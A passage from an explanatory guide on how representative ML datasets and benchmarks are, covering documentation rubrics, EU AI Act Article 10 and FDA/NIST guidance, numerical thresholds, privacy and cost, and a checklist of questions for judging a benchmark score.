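The answers in the middle column could all be true, but a reader can't do much with them. If the app is right on 85% of the outdoor photos and 70% of the greenhouse ones, its plain score is 79%. With the good answers, a reader can work out that the figure for the log is 82%, with a margin of error of about 2 points, and that it might not hold for users who refused. The word "high-quality" in the poor version also suggests that the photos may not resemble those gardeners take, which are often blurred.

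### How well creators document their data

In *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) drew on the practices of archivists and librarians to develop a rubric for rating dataset documentation. Representativeness is one of its 19 items. To meet the minimum standard, creators must define the population and discuss "the extent to which the sampling procedure is representative of the population". To meet the standard of excellence, they must also reflect on how their process for making the dataset, particularly the sampling, affects extrinsic bias. Raters give a pass or fail on the minimum standard, and "full", "partial" or "none" on the standard of excellence.

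The minimum standard is very low because raters are instructed to pass any amount or type of discussion, regardless of its quality. The poor answers about tomato leaves would probably pass, since they name a source and call the sample representative.

Even so, raters found the item hard to apply at first. Three people rated 25 datasets from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, in four rounds, and Bhardwaj and colleagues improved the instructions after each round. The raters disagreed about representativeness on 2 of 5 datasets in the first round, 6 of 10 in the second, 2 of 5 in the third and none of 5 in the last. In the last round they read each other's comments and could change their ratings, so the perfect agreement came partly from discussion. That round also covered only five datasets. Even if the raters' true disagreement rate were 45%, they would agree on all five about one time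 in 20.

The team then revised 13 of the items and dropped one. For *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (2024), pairs of raters assessed 30 more datasets from 2021 to 2023, again with discussion. Agreement was high, with a median correlation of 0.90 per dataset, where 1 is perfect. The best-documented dataset met 86% of the minimum standards and the worst met 39%. Two datasets fully met none of the standards of excellence.

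The median share of minimum documentation standards that datasets met fell from 78% in 2021 to 67% in 2022 and 61% in 2023, although NeurIPS had tightened its requirements. With about ten datasets per year, the decline could be chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues list six items on which creators most need help, such as ethics and environmental footprint, and representativeness isn't one of them. Its absence from the list is weak evidence of good sampling, because a single sentence about representativeness is enough to meet the minimum standard.

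A completed form can also contain little useful information. Of the 25 datasets in the earlier study, six had no datasheet or similar document. The creators of another filled in a datasheet, but when asked whether they would update the dataset, they answered only "GitHub", a website for sharing code.

Other rating schemes differ mainly in how much they demand. *TEDI* (2025) uses yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a document mentions a measurement of diversity or separate results for important groups. *BetterBench* (2024) grades benchmarks on a scale:

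| Points | What the benchmark's creators provide |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on representativeness or sampling |
| 5 | A mention that representativeness matters, with minimal analysis |
| 10 | A general discussion of representativeness and sampling, without a full analysis or treatment of biases |
| 15 | A detailed account of the sampling, measures of population coverage, possible biases and known limitations |

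On this scale, the poor tomato answers would get about 5 points and the good ones close to 15. This scale is the most useful of these schemes for judging a claim, because full marks require numbers that a reader can check. But the points are for describing the sample, so an honest description of a very skewed sample could earn all 15.

*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) presents DataRubrics, which covers ten aspects of data quality, including the data's source, annotation and reproducibility. Its creators applied it by hand to 100 papers submitted to the NeurIPS datasets track, and had a language model rate papers from other conferences. The paper argues that major conferences lack standardised, quantifiable criteria for data quality, and that this may let poor datasets through. Automatic rating would take much less work, but a model that reads only the paper can't detect a gap in the sampling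 frame that the dataset's creators didn't report.

NeurIPS now requires a machine-readable description of each dataset, called a Croissant file. Hosting platforms fill in only the core fields, so authors must add some "Responsible AI" fields themselves. In a post on the track's development, NeurIPS acknowledges that it needs shared frameworks for assessing coverage and representativeness.

### What official texts require

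The most demanding legal text is Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants. Their training, validation and test data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, and reflect the geographical, behavioural or functional setting of that use. A developer can meet these requirements by combining datasets, so no single dataset has to match the whole population.

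The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these rules from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Developers need to check the Act's current consolidated text for the date that applies to them. One reason for the proposal was that the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had missed their 2025 deadline for the technical standards meant to spell out the Act's requirements, including those on data quality. Regulators presume that a developer who follows an officially recognised standard complies with the requirements it covers.

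American texts are less binding. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on medical devices that contain AI. It recommends that manufacturers explain how their data represent the device's intended patients and report performance for subgroups defined by characteristics such as age and sex. Even final FDA guidance is not law, but a manufacturer that ignores it risks questions during the agency's review. In January 2026 NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. Its practices are voluntary and start with defining the purpose of an evaluation and choosing benchmarks to suit it.

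For health data, the international project STANDING Together published 29 consensus recommendations in December 2024. Some are for dataset creators, who should describe which groups the data include and which are missing. The others are for data users, who should check whether a system works less well for some groups. This division is sensible because a hospital in another country may have to consider groups that the dataset's creators never thought of.

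### How representative is "sufficiently" representative?

Under Article 10, whether data are sufficiently representative depends on the system's purpose, so a developer has to define the target population first. The word "sufficiently" leaves open which attributes to compare, whether to aim for proportional shares or enough cases from each group, and how large a mismatch is acceptable. If two competent auditors examined the same hiring system, one could accept the data because older applicants make up the right share, while the other could reject them because they include only 40 older applicants.

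A numerical threshold would prevent some of these disputes. Developers would know in advance what they had to achieve, and couldn't decide after seeing the data that whatever they had was sufficient. Some thresholds also guarantee something about the score. Suppose the rule is that the total variation distance between the sample's group shares and the population's must be at most 0.05. If a system's accuracy lies between 60% and 90% in every group, wrong shares can then distort its overall accuracy by at most

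0.05 × (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points.

But a sample could meet this limit and still include no one from a group that makes up 4% of the population. The guarantee would then depend on the system's accuracy for people it was never tested on. Developers could also make a sample pass by merging groups, since merging never increases the distance and often reduces it. The rule would also reject good coverage samples. The bank's test set with 500 sentences from each group of callers has a distance of 0.45, although it is much better than a proportional sample for comparing the groups.

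A minimum number of cases per group would avoid the last problem, but no single minimum suits every case. The 246 cases calculated earlier for a margin of 5 points are easy to find among adults with diabetes but impossible to find for a disease that affects 80 people in the country. A regulator might prefer that those 80 people have an imprecisely tested system rather than none at all. For a system that could kill someone, a margin of 5 points may be far too wide.

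The case against a single number for all systems is convincing, but it doesn't justify having no numbers. Developers could set their own before collecting the data, by deciding which groups they will report on, how precise each figure must be, and how much of the population the frame may miss. They would have to justify these choices by the harm an error could do. Standards for one type of product, such as software that reads mammograms, could then set minimum values, because the purpose and the relevant groups vary much less within one type.

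### Privacy, cost and unforeseen uses

*AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) points out that data protection rules may forbid dataset creators to store or disclose attributes such as race or belief, which prevents the public from checking some of a dataset's statistical properties. A team that doesn't know its participants' ethnicity can't show that it has enough people from each ethnic group, and guessing ethnicity with a model would add errors and raise privacy problems.

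Article 10 partly solves this problem. In exceptional cases, it lets developers of high-risk systems process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, if other data would not do and they follow strict safeguards, including deleting the data afterwards. This doesn't allow them to publish the data, but they can publish the number of people and the accuracy for each group, merging groups so small that someone could identify a member. They can also let an independent auditor check these figures against the records, though outside readers still have to trust the auditor. Instead of recording everyone's group, they can ask a small random sample of people to state theirs voluntarily, although those who agree may differ from those who don't.

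Another objection is the amount of work involved. Rating a dataset with Bhardwaj and colleagues' rubric took about an hour in the later rounds. Two raters for each of the 987 papers submitted to the NeurIPS datasets track in 2023 would have needed almost 2,000 hours, not counting any time spent checking the data. But most of the information that readers need is easy to record while the team is collecting data. The tomato team needed to record two weights, the size of the log and a note about who was missing. Labelling enough items from every group takes much more work, and a team that can't do it can make a narrower claim.

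Being open about a dataset's limitations may also create legal risk. Partnership on AI notes that a court could require a company to hand over its records of how it made decisions about a dataset, and calls for research on how policy could encourage companies to share this information without undue risk. For now, some companies will probably document less than they know, so a missing list of limitations is not evidence that a dataset has none.

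Creators can also object, correctly, that they can't document suitability for uses they don't foresee. Such uses are common, since researchers often take benchmarks from one field to another. But creators don't need to predict the uses if they publish the frame, the inclusion probabilities and the attributes they recorded, because someone with a different population can then reweight the data or see that it lacks a group they need. Whoever claims that the data represents the new population has to defend that claim. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard quote a proposal by Kelly and colleagues, from a 2019 opinion paper, that each healthcare provider assemble a test set from its own patients. Where the risk is high, they suggest running a new system in "shadow mode", without acting on its predictions, and monitoring it once it is in use.

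### Questions for a reader who has only the paper and the data

The order of these questions matters because a poor answer to one limits what a good answer to a later one can show.

1. Which population is the score supposed to describe? If the paper doesn't name the units, place, period and conditions of use, treat the score as a result on these particular items and nothing more.

2. What list or source did the items come from, and which parts of the population does it miss? If the paper doesn't say, count the items by website, hospital, country or project where the data allow it. A claim about the whole population then needs an assumption about the missing part. If 10% is missing, overall accuracy could lie anywhere in a range 10 points wide.

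3. How did the creators choose items from that source? If they did not draw at random, or did not record the chances, the margin of error leaves out selection error, so even a large lead over another system doesn't prove that the system is better for the whole population.

4. What did they remove afterwards? Removing blurred, ambiguous or hard-to-score items has probably raised the score. Removing items that a particular model answered correctly makes comparisons with that model unfair. If the paper gives no count of rejected items, the score applies only to items that would have passed the same filter.

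5. Do the group shares match the population's, or did the creators balance them on purpose? If they balanced them and published no weights, use the results for each group and ignore the overall average, unless you know the population's shares and can reweight it yourself.

6. How many independent items are there from the smallest group in the claim? Count them, and treat items from the same patient, passage or code repository as partly repeated. With 30 independent items and an accuracy of about 80%, the margin is 14 points, so drop any claim about a modest difference.

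7. What evidence do the creators give that the sample matches the population? If they cite only the dataset's size, a diversity score or a model's good performance, they have not compared it with the population, and the word "representative" adds nothing to the claim. Read 60 items picked at random. If a kind of item that you consider important doesn't appear at all, it probably makes up less than 5% of the dataset.

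8. When did the creators collect the items, and could the model have seen them in training? If there are no dates, don't apply the score to the present. If the items were public before the model's training, its score may be higher than it would be on new items of the same kind.

9. How does your own use differ from the population in the paper? If you can't tell, the score is at most a reason to try the system. Draw 200 of your own cases at random, have someone who doesn't know the system's answers label them, and rely on that result even if the published benchmark is a hundred times larger.
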